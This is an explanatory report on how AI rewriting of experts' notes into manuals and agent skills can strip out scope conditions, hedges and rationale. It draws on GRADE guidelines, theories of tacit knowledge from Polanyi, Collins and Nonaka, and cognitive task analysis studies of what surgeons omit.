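# What Is Lost When AI Rewrites Experts' Experience into Polished Guidance

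## How an expert's experience becomes written guidance

Much of the advice people follow at work began as somebody's experience. A nurse, an engineer or an editor learns over years what tends to work and tells a colleague or writes it down. Their organisation later turns that advice into a guideline, a checklist or a training page. Organisations increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this last step. The models write quickly and cleanly, but it is unclear whether their versions keep the conditions and doubts that made the advice useful.

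Take an invented example. A pump technician leaves a note for the people who will take over her shift:

> On the older pumps I usually wait about ten minutes before trusting the pressure, longer if the line has been opened. If it wavers I suspect the seal, though I have been wrong.

A model polishes the note for the site manual:

> Wait 10 minutes. If the pressure fluctuates, replace the seal.

The manual's version is easier to find and follow, and on many nights it would do no harm. But it drops "on the older pumps", a scope condition (a statement of when, where or for whom advice holds), so the ten minutes now apply to every pump on the site. It also drops "usually" and "about", hedges that marked limited certainty and from which a newcomer could gather that ten minutes was a rule of thumb. The exception for an opened line is missing, though that is the case in which ten minutes is too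 short. The manual turns the technician's suspicion about the seal into a diagnosis, and then into a repair she never mentioned. It also omits her admission that she has been wrong, which was the only sign that a wavering pressure can have another cause.

The manual also lacks the rationale, the reason behind a piece of advice, which lets a reader judge when to depart from it. The model did not remove this. The technician never wrote why the older pumps need ten minutes, or what opening the line does to the reading. She may have thought it too obvious to write, or she may never have worked it out and only noticed over the years that early readings misled her.

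### Two losses, at telling and at rewriting

Researchers on expertise distinguish explicit knowledge, which somebody has already stated in words, numbers, diagrams or rules, from tacit knowledge, which a person can use to act or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. In *The Knowledge We Can't Afford to Lose*, Fong (2026) gives the examples of a nurse who notices that something is wrong before the monitor confirms it and a tradesperson who hears a fault in a machine. Theorists disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be put into words.

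The technician's skill reaches a newcomer through several steps. In practice, she watches the gauge, listens to the motor and decides. She then explains some of this to somebody, aloud or in writing. Specialists call it elicitation when an interviewer or analyst sets out to draw the knowledge from her, for instance by going through her past decisions. Her explanation leaves a record, such as a note, a transcript or a chat log. A person or a model then edits the record into a lasting rule or procedure, which is called codification. Finally, a reader acts on the text. The reader may be a new technician or an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision.

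An expert's knowledge can be lost at two stages. Some never reaches the page when the expert describes their experience. Rewriting can then remove written signs of the expert's judgment, such as "usually", "on the older pumps" or "I have been wrong". Each loss needs its own evidence.

To measure what is lost when an expert explains a task, a researcher has to watch her work or test her on cases, then compare the results with what she said. The loss at rewriting is easier to study, because the researcher can compare the record with the edited text, often without meeting the expert. Findings about one loss do not transfer to the other. If experts leave out most of their decisions when they explain a task, that is not evidence against language models, since a model that kept every word of the pump note would still pass on no rationale. A count of deleted hedges also does not show that the deletions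 did harm, because people sometimes hedge out of politeness or to protect themselves, and a text without those hedges may be better.

Some losses are hard to place in either category. Fong remarks that technology cannot fully capture the hesitation in an expert's voice. If the technician pauses for three seconds before saying "ten minutes", the transcript contains only "ten minutes", and no later editor can restore the pause. Because her doubt was never written down, it counts as loss at telling. Classification is harder when one system gathers the material and writes the finished document in a single run. Unless someone keeps the intermediate record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the expert never mentioned a missing exception or the system cut it.

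### What a request to polish, simplify or structure asks for

A language model edits a text by writing a new one, piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of the source, the user's instruction and the output so far. The model has no access to the pump, so anything it adds to the note comes from patterns in its training text, and in manuals a faulty seal is usually replaced.

The instruction is often a single verb. "Polish" means to keep the same meaning in better prose, with correct grammar, fewer words and an even tone. To an editor doing this, "usually" and "about" look like surplus words and "though I have been wrong" looks like an aside. "Simplify" means to use shorter sentences and more common words, so that a less expert reader can follow. Conditions tend to be in subordinate clauses, and an editor who breaks up a long sentence can easily drop the clause or separate it from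 the advice it limited. "Structure" means to use headings, numbered steps or filled-in fields. A numbered step normally opens with a command, and "replace the seal" works better as a command than "suspect the seal".

None of these verbs is about certainty. The user has not said whether the doubts are part of the content or the style, but the output has to treat them as one or the other. The request itself creates these pressures, and experiments are needed to find out how much they affect what actual models write. A careful human editor faces the same pressures but can ask the technician what she meant.

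Software companies now offer ways to turn experience into written guidance for AI agents. An agent skill is a file of procedures and know-how that an agent reads before doing a task. According to the documentation of the French AI company Mistral, the fastest way to make one is to finish a piece of work with the assistant and then ask it to "turn this into a Skill". The assistant drafts the file, lists its contents and proposes it for review. The safeguard is therefore a person reading the draft, who can spot a wrong step but is unlikely to notice a missing exception unless they remember the original work.

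A skill file could hold the technician's whole note, so the format does not force the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as an instruction document, supporting resources, and conditions that govern when an agent should use it. The definition expressly covers heuristics, failure modes and how to judge that a task is complete. The formal conditions, though, determine whether the agent should open the file. "Longer if the line has been opened" qualifies a single instruction inside it, so it would have to be kept in the instruction document.

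### GRADE, a system for writing doubt into advice

Medicine has worked on a version of this problem for a quarter of a century. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with how health care graded its advice. Many of the panels that write clinical guidelines now use its system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The system's defining feature is that a panel makes two judgments and reports them separately.

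The panel rates the quality of evidence, meaning how far the studies behind a recommendation can be trusted, as high, moderate, low or very low. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) lists five reasons for lowering the rating: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and publication bias (the tendency of unwelcome results to go unpublished). Three findings, including a very large effect, can raise the rating.

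The other judgment is the strength of the recommendation, which reflects how confident the panel is that a treatment's good effects outweigh the bad across the patients it has in mind. Strength depends partly on the quality of the evidence, but also on how close the trade-off is, how much patients' preferences vary, and cost. A panel can therefore have excellent evidence and still make a weak recommendation. In one of the handbook's examples, good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average in a form of inoperable lung cancer, but with more harm and burden. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would refuse it, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly. A strong recommendation can also rest on low-quality evidence. Only such evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who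 is bleeding inside the skull, but a strong recommendation may be right because the patient's life is at stake.

Weak recommendations, which many panels call conditional, deliberately leave room for judgment. A weak recommendation means that the benefits probably outweigh the harms but appreciable uncertainty remains. Most patients would want the treatment, but many would not, so the clinician has to help each one reach a decision that fits their values and should expect to spend more time doing it. According to the handbook, an institution may use adherence to a strong recommendation as a measure of performance, but for a weak one it could only check whether proper deliberation took place. An edit that turned weak advice into strong would therefore expose clinicians to audit against a rule that no panel had made. Schünemann and colleagues add that even strong recommendations should not be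 treated as dictates.

A single verb can convey how strong a recommendation is. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on the chronic failure of transplanted lungs uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. An editor who does not know this convention could take "we suggest" for a more timid way of saying the same thing.

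If a rewrite keeps only the strength of a recommendation or only the certainty of its evidence, a reader also cannot work out the missing label from the other. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, gives the current rule that panels should in general make strong recommendations only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty, but practice is looser. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, a systematic review, counts 864 recommendations from guidelines that used GRADE, of which 680 (79 per cent) were conditional and 184 were strong. Of the strong ones, 104 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In that set, a reader who inferred the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of its evidence would often have been wrong. Those guidelines served as a comparison group in a study of traditional Chinese medicine, so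 the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

The pump technician has no panel to rate her certainty and no standard labels for it. She expresses doubt informally, with words like "usually" and "I suspect," which are easier to mistake for a manner of speaking. GRADE guidelines are useful to researchers because they express doubt in a fixed vocabulary, so any change to it is visible.

### How organisations now use AI to write up what their staff know

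In the best-documented case, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released an open-source tool called colleague.skill in late March 2026. According to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Zhou wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, and within days the project had nearly 15,000 stars, a mark of users' interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

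*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program to which a user supplies a particular person's chat logs, work documents, emails or screenshots. A language model extracts procedures, standards, rules of thumb and lessons from past work into one file, and communication style and ways of dealing with people into another. The program then combines the two into a skill that an agent can load. For a software engineer, the result might be an ordered checklist for reviewing code, with authentication checked before input validation and both before minor matters. Users can correct the skill in plain language and return to earlier versions.

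The design's source material is mostly messages to colleagues who already knew the situation, so much of what both sides took for granted was never written down. Splitting the material into two files also means deciding where each hedge belongs. "I usually wait" could go into the work file as a fact about pumps or into the style file as a habit of speech, and a user who loads only the work file would never see the hedges filed as style. The makers do not claim that a skill reproduces the person faithfully or improves anyone's work. They leave open whether it would catch the same problems in code as the original reviewer, and they warn that users' corrections can make contested material look more settled than it is.

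The World of Chinese (2026) reported in May that companies had gone beyond offering such tools and begun requiring employees to package their work into reusable skills. In *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, a China Daily report from June, Hou (2026) cites industry insiders who describe the same practice, and quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who considers it not entirely reasonable. Neither report names a company that does it, but Hou describes one working example from an anonymous source at a gaming media company in Shandong province. With the consent of an employee who had resigned, the company built an AI stand-in from his working habits and conversations. It answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations, though the source conceded that it was not as smart as the former employee.

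It is unclear how common this is. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) cites a report by the recruitment platform Zhaopin and Peking University's National School of Development, in which 59.7 per cent of enterprises had used "digital employees" to some degree and 13.4 per cent had added them to the formal headcount. These figures cover AI agents in general and do not show how many of them run on a file distilled from a particular person's experience.

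Some workers have responded with a tool of their own. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, built an "anti-distillation skill" that removes the know-how from a document but keeps it looking professional. China Daily tried it on a piece of editorial guidance. The original advised writers to open a feature with a character in a specific scene full of action, and to bring out the theme through dialogue, mannerisms or a critical decision. The rewritten version advised that openings can take different forms and that the choice depends on the desired effect. This was one passage, rewritten by a tool designed to remove its substance, so it doesn't show what ordinary polishing does. It does show that counting hedges can be a misleading way to measure the loss. The pump manual lost its judgment by becoming too definite, but this advice became too qualified for any writer to use, and a count of hedges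 would have rated it the more careful text.

Two product managers disagree about how much there is to lose. Xiao Bo, who works at a large Chinese internet company, told China Daily that texts often omit the mistakes and sudden insights through which people learn, and that a master craftsman's sense of touch is hard to write down at all. Zheng Jianan, who works at another company, thinks much of most people's work was already standardised and that AI only makes this visible.

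## What theories of tacit knowledge say can be written down

Scholars have argued for more than sixty years about how much of an expert's judgment, such as the pump technician's, can be written down. Some think she could have put nearly all of hers in the note if she had been given enough incentive. Others think no text, however good, could contain all of it.

### Polanyi on knowing more than we can tell

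The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually cannot say how. She may even have a wrong theory of how she does it and still be able to ride.

Recognising a face is similar. Any description of a friend would also fit millions of strangers, yet we pick out the friend at a glance. The British police of the time used a file of 550 facial features, including eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness put together a likeness. Even a description this structured served only as one clue among others. Polanyi makes the same point about medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

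Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person is aware of things in two ways. She has focal awareness of the whole she attends to, such as the ball, a face or an illness. She has only subsidiary awareness of the many particulars she relies on without attending to them, such as the feel of the bat or the set of a mouth. A blindfolded person who starts to feel their way with a stick notices it jerking against the hand, but with practice stops noticing the jerks and feels the objects at the far end. The particulars have meaning only through the whole they contribute to, so turning attention to them spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

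When an expert explains her work, she must shift her attention from what she is working on, such as a pump, to the clues she normally relies on. Some of those clues will look different or insignificant once she isolates them.

Polanyi thought explanation could help people learn a skill. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, which he considered useful in training, and analysing a whole into its parts can deepen a person's understanding if they then put the parts back together. But he held that such a list of parts is never complete, and that nobody acquires a skill by learning the parts separately. The pupil still has to discover how to coordinate them, which the teacher was unable to put into words. Polanyi also held that every explicit statement depends on somebody understanding it, and that understanding is itself tacit, so even a perfect manual needs a reader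 who can already do part of the work.

Researchers disagree about how much experts act without deliberating. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, defend Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model, in which novices follow explicit rules and experts in familiar situations do what normally works. A good teacher can put some of this into words, but the explanation only approximates the intuition. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, one of the critics they discuss, argues that the Dreyfus model badly underestimates analysis and search in expert thinking. If he is right, experts could report more of the steps in their thinking than the model implies.

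### The laboratories that tried to copy a laser

Polanyi's examples are mostly things everyone can do. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which specialists had every reason to write their knowledge down and could tell at once whether they had passed it on. He had not heard of Polanyi when he did the research, and a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories and later at five in North America. The laser was neither large nor costly, and someone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days.

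Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory where the laser already worked. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Even after visiting, many laboratories failed and had to visit or telephone again, and one group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

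The reason was often that the successful laboratory did not know which of its own habits mattered. One source supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British team shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. The equations were correct but more exact than necessary, and nobody had added that a rough approximation would do. Such a remark is easy to leave out of a formal document.

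The study does not show that a laser of this kind is impossible to describe in writing, because scientists withheld some information deliberately. University laboratories felt they were competing, and several scientists said they answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Authors wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would end. He also warned that the field is not typical of science, since he chose it because it was new and its knowledge was unusually visible.

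Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories did not successfully repeat the measurement until 1999, some twenty years later. He blames at least part of the delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

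Collins eventually decided that "tacit" covered three different kinds of knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, he separates them by what stops somebody from putting the knowledge into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an example from the laser. Its circuit included a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long, its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) would be too high, and the laser would not fire. Physicists who had seen a working laser copied the odd metal frame that held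 the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and could succeed without knowing why. Physicists later understood the role of inductance, and the point entered the literature. Better writing can capture this kind of knowledge piece by piece, once somebody notices that it is missing.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi stated the rule for it in *Personal Knowledge*. For a given tilt, the curvature of the rider's path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the same tilt calls for a curve with four times the radius. The rule is complete and correct, but no one can ride by following it because people cannot calculate fast enough, though a machine might. Writing can therefore capture somatic knowledge in principle, as science or as a specification for an engineer, but it does little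 for someone who wants to learn the skill.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person, as a language does. In a magazine article quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says a cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance but collective knowledge to ride in traffic. She has to read other road users, whose customs vary from place to place and change over time. People learn these customs by living among those who have them. Collins holds that collective knowledge cannot be made explicit as far as anyone can now foresee, though he leaves open that some genius may one day explain it. Better writing would not help much, because a text can record a custom as it stood on one day, but the reader would still have to judge whether it applies to the case in front of them.

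Most real skills mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge, which makes the scheme harder to use than it looks. Pinch (2013) also questions whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions. The scheme is still useful for sorting the knowledge behind the pump note. Knowing what opening the line does to the pressure is probably relational, since she could find out and say. Knowing the sound of a healthy motor is partly somatic. Knowing how much wavering this site tolerates before somebody wakes the supervisor is collective.

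### The bread machine and the quarrel over conversion

Management scholars were more hopeful, largely because of the work of Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. In *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, Nonaka (1994) claims that organisations create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms in four ways. People share tacit knowledge by working side by side (socialisation), put it into concepts (externalisation), sort and merge explicit knowledge (combination), and absorb explicit knowledge through practice until it becomes tacit (internalisation). Externalisation is the controversial one. Nonaka says it depends on rounds of dialogue in which people find a metaphor, refine it into an analogy and finally build a model.

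Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a home bread-making machine launched by the Japanese company Matsushita in 1987. The prototype made poor bread, so the software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After repeated failures, she came up with the phrase "twisting stretch" for what he did to the dough. She could not write mechanical specifications, so she told the engineers to make the propeller move faster or more strongly, and they adjusted it. They also fitted ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as it turned. After about a year of trial and error, the machine reproduced the baker's stretch. Nonaka and Takeuchi say this converted a craftsman's tacit skill into an explicit concept and a product.

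Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argues that Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi. They treat tacit knowledge as a set of rules that nobody has put into words yet. For Polanyi, the tacit part is whatever a person relies on while attending to something else. If Tanaka examines how she kneads, she is thinking about kneading instead of doing it, and she now relies on other details that she isn't examining. Tsoukas grants that she articulated the technical part of the skill, but he thinks the rest shows only in the bread she makes. The organisation theorist Stephen Gourlay similarly finds that Nonaka and Takeuchi's theory omits inherently tacit knowledge altogether.

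Nonaka and Georg von Krogh later defended the theory in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which places tacit and explicit knowledge along a continuum. This answers the view that the two are separate substances, but Tsoukas had also objected to the continuum. He sees tacit and explicit knowledge as two sides of one coin, and thinks even the most explicit knowledge rests on something tacit.

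The phrase "twisting stretch" was useful and the bread machine worked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that craft knowledge cannot leave the craftsman. But engineers who had never touched dough could not follow the phrase, so the company sent them to the hotel to knead as well. The division chief concluded, "If the craftsmen cannot explain their skills, then the engineers should become craftsmen." Conversion holds up well as a claim about what can end up in a product, but the case supports Tsoukas on what a document can teach a reader who lacks the experience.

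In his view, the phrase helped by directing the learner's attention, as experienced people do when they teach with remarks such as "look at this" or "compare this to that". Such remarks remind people already doing the work about features they had stopped noticing, but they do not contain the skill.

### Codification as a question of cost

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray were sceptical of the discussion of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), they argue that people often call knowledge tacit when it has simply not been written down, because doing so would cost more than it would bring in. On this view, whether knowledge gets written down depends on the cost of writing and the number of people who could use the result, not on the nature of the skill. A manual is worth much more to a firm with pumps in thirty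 countries than to one that trains a new technician every few years. The economists accept that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words but consider it of little interest to social science.

They also explain why knowledge can look tacit when it isn't. A group may have learned its terms and rules from a shared text, or "codebook", so long ago that nobody mentions it any more. An outsider hears experts understanding each other without explanation and takes this for intuition. For example, the codebook for the phrase "we suggest" in a transplant guideline is the GRADE system's documents.

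Much of the laser story fits their view. The early articles gave little detail because their authors gained priority by publishing but nothing by helping rivals, and a far fuller description appeared once somebody took the trouble to write one. The banister rail fits less well, because the laboratory that supplied the equations could not have written that a rough shape would do until somebody discovered it.

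### Whether language models have tacit knowledge of their own

A model that had learned a trade's tacit knowledge from its training data might restore what an expert left out, as well as tidying what the expert wrote. Recent writers disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they mean different things by "tacit".

Collins and Thorne think that models mostly lack tacit knowledge. Their main evidence is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The paper looked respectable, and one physicist remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and ignored it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, they knew the type of argument, and something in the style was off. Physicists learn to judge this way through years of mostly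 spoken exchanges within small groups, which models take no part in. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach a similar verdict from the written record alone, but they think physicists would not be comfortable replacing a sense of relevance with a statistical measure of it.

The claim about access is weaker inside a company than in physics. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of their conversation, and tools such as colleague.skill now feed these messages to a model. They also imagine a model that sits in on physicists' conversations and learns as Collins did over 45 years among them. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialism, which Collins lacks too.

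Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, reaches the opposite conclusion using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if, roughly, one internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule covers, whether or not the system can state the rule. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding argues that language models can. Her conclusion is compatible with the earlier one, because a model may have tacit knowledge of grammar in Davies's sense without knowing which noises worry the staff of a particular pumping station. Even a model that had such knowledge might not write it down, because people who have it often don't either.

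### What each position implies for AI editing

If Cowan, David and Foray are right, AI should reduce the loss by making writing cheaper. A long note with every condition intact now costs hardly more to produce than a short one, so organisations should end up with more guidance and more exceptions in it. Experts still have to spend time explaining what they know, unless a model can reduce that time too, and readers' time is as scarce as before, which is a reason to cut. But if models drop conditions such as "on the older pumps" even when nobody has asked for a shorter text, the cost of writing cannot be the explanation, and the cause must lie in the request or in how the model edits.

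Nonaka's theory supports AI editing less than its optimism suggests. Polishing a finished note only turns explicit knowledge into other explicit knowledge. Nonaka calls this combination, and warns that on its own it can become a superficial interpretation of what people already know. Externalisation needs somebody to question the expert and try out phrases. On his account, an assistant could create knowledge by interviewing the technician, but not by only cleaning up her prose. Such editing might also destroy knowledge, because an editor would replace an expression as odd as "twisting stretch" with something more standard.

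Tsoukas's account suggests that the damage would depend on the form of the sentence. "If it wavers I suspect the seal" directs a newcomer's attention to the wavering and one possible cause, and leaves them to look for themselves, whereas "Replace the seal" gives them no reason to look further. A rewrite could keep every fact and still stop teaching newcomers what to look for.

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge need separate forecasts. Polishing cannot supply relational knowledge that the expert left out, but the model might add it if another laboratory or factory has published it, as it could now add the advice to keep the capacitor's lead short. With local exceptions, the model may instead remove knowledge that the expert supplied. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which a settled body of writing is so dominant that a model misses a small change that makes the usual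 answer wrong. Their example is a set of altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors. ChatGPT failed one of these in 2023, and models succeeded about a year later. Collins and Thorne credit new written discussion or manual fixes rather than better reasoning, though improvement on one puzzle cannot show which explanation is right. A technician's exception is also a small departure from what most manuals contain, so it would be at risk in the same way.

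The prospects are worst for collective knowledge. If Collins is right, a text works only for readers who already share the practice, however well it is written. Polishing the text can make this limit harder to see. The technician's note, with its "usually" and "I suspect", reads like one colleague talking to another, and a stranger might sense that something is missing and ask. The manual entry looks complete to everyone. The fringe paper shows that a professional finish proves little, and the physicists who saw through it relied partly on style, which is one of the things a model's rewrite makes uniform.

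Researchers could test this last forecast by giving the rough note and the polished version to experienced technicians and to newcomers, then recording what each group does and how sure they feel. If Collins is right, the experienced group should do well with either version, while the newcomers should do poorly with both but feel more confident with the polished one. If the polished version closed the gap between the groups, that would support the economists' view.

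## How much experts leave out when they explain, and whether AI can recover it

All the theorists above would expect an expert's first explanation to be incomplete, though for different reasons. Psychologists have tried to measure how much is missing by questioning experts more closely and counting what they had left out. Their main tool is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, judge and decide while they work, as well as what they visibly do. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, found more than 100 such methods in the literature.

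### The critical decision method

One of the best known is the critical decision method. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on the psychologist Gary Klein's website, he and two colleagues developed it in 1988 with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, in a project for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer asks about one real, non-routine event rather than the job in general. The technician would probably repeat the manual if asked how she starts a pump, but to describe the night a pump nearly failed, she has to remember what she saw and when. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes the method as a version of an older interview technique with added probes, which are prepared questions about which cues mattered, how the expert told similar things apart and how typical the case seemed.

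The interviewer goes over the same event several times. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, did this with ten infectious-disease specialists:

1. The specialist chose a recent case that had been hard to diagnose or treat, and told it from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer and the specialist checked the timeline, marked the main events and noted the specialist's goal at each.
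3. The interviewer went back through the timeline with probes, asking for instance about gut feelings and how the specialist knew something that had suddenly come to mind.
4. The interviewer changed the facts and asked what the specialist would have done, for example if the patient had caught a different pathogen.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides templates for interviewing experts. Interviewers ask what information the expert used, where it came from, and whether the expert had to modify any official guidance. They also ask about a time when the expert noticed something others missed, and whether the expert was right. They want to know what a novice would have missed, because that is what a manual for novices most needs. In *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design*, researchers asked emergency physicians and congenital heart disease specialists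 such questions to see how their thinking differed.

A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the storeys she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman calls the rule valuable but unlikely to be allowed in a standard operating procedure. Several of Islam's specialists described deciding to wait and watch instead of prescribing an antibiotic, which leaves an observer almost nothing to see.

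*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows what the method can add to a textbook. Premature babies in neonatal intensive care can develop necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with one to three years in the unit, for an hour and a half to two hours each. She asked the nurses first for a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then for one where they had wrongly suspected it and one where they had missed the signs.

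The nursing texts of the time often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the baby's colour, activity and general look. They compared each sign with that baby's own chart, and knew which signs should come next if the disease was developing. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made a nurse suspicious. Two or more, combined with signs of infection, usually made her call a doctor or the charge nurse so that feeding could stop. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant that the baby needed attention at once. Militello had expected the experienced nurses to reason differently from the newer ones, but found few differences. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. The gap she documented was therefore mainly between the nurses and their textbooks, and the nurses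 could explain a good deal that the books left out when somebody asked them.

### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a training course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states as a general rule that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, also helped run two of the surgical studies that produced similar figures.

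Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor who only watched. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and they were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst then interviewed each surgeon about the film and used the interviews to draw up two checklists. One listed 26 essential steps, and the other listed decision points, such as whether the bowel was clean enough and how hard one can push without causing harm. The researchers then checked which items each surgeon had mentioned on film.

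The surgeons mentioned 61, 46 and 50 per cent of the steps. When the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50, 30 and 26 per cent. The scores for decisions were 43, 25 and 38 per cent, so the surgeons left out 57 to 75 per cent of them.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because of how the researchers built the checklists. The team could find no agreed standard, so one analyst wrote both lists from the pooled interview answers of the same three surgeons. A surgeon could therefore lose a mark for a point that only a colleague considered important. Some decisions also arise only with some patients, such as choosing between a cold and a hot snare when there is a polyp to remove, but the checklist had no column for decisions that did not come up. The paper also says the decision list has 14 items in one place and 16 in another. The scores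 match 7, 4 and 6 items out of 16.

In a later study at the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three other surgeons helped create the reference list used to assess the teaching. The teachers omitted 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the actions. The list had only five decisions, so mentioning one more would have raised a surgeon's score for decisions by 20 percentage points.

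The 2014 experiment also measured how much the interview recovered. The surgeons covered 44 per cent of the whole list when they described the operation without prompting, and 66 per cent with the interviewer's probes. About three fifths of what they had first left out was still missing.

The third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), compared ways of collecting a description. Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. Those working from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description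 about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon was interviewed, we can't tell how much of that advantage came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

### How far the figure generalises

"About 70 per cent" is a fair summary of these results for decisions in surgical teaching, but they are weak evidence for a general rule about experts. Across the three studies, at most fifteen surgeons explained a procedure without an interviewer's help, and all of them described physical operations. They explained aloud, and in two of the studies they were teaching at the same time. None of the studies measured what experts put in a written protocol, which they have time to revise and colleagues have time to correct. The share omitted also depends on what the researchers count. It was closer to half for actions, and it will always be larger when the explanations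 are compared with a longer reference list.

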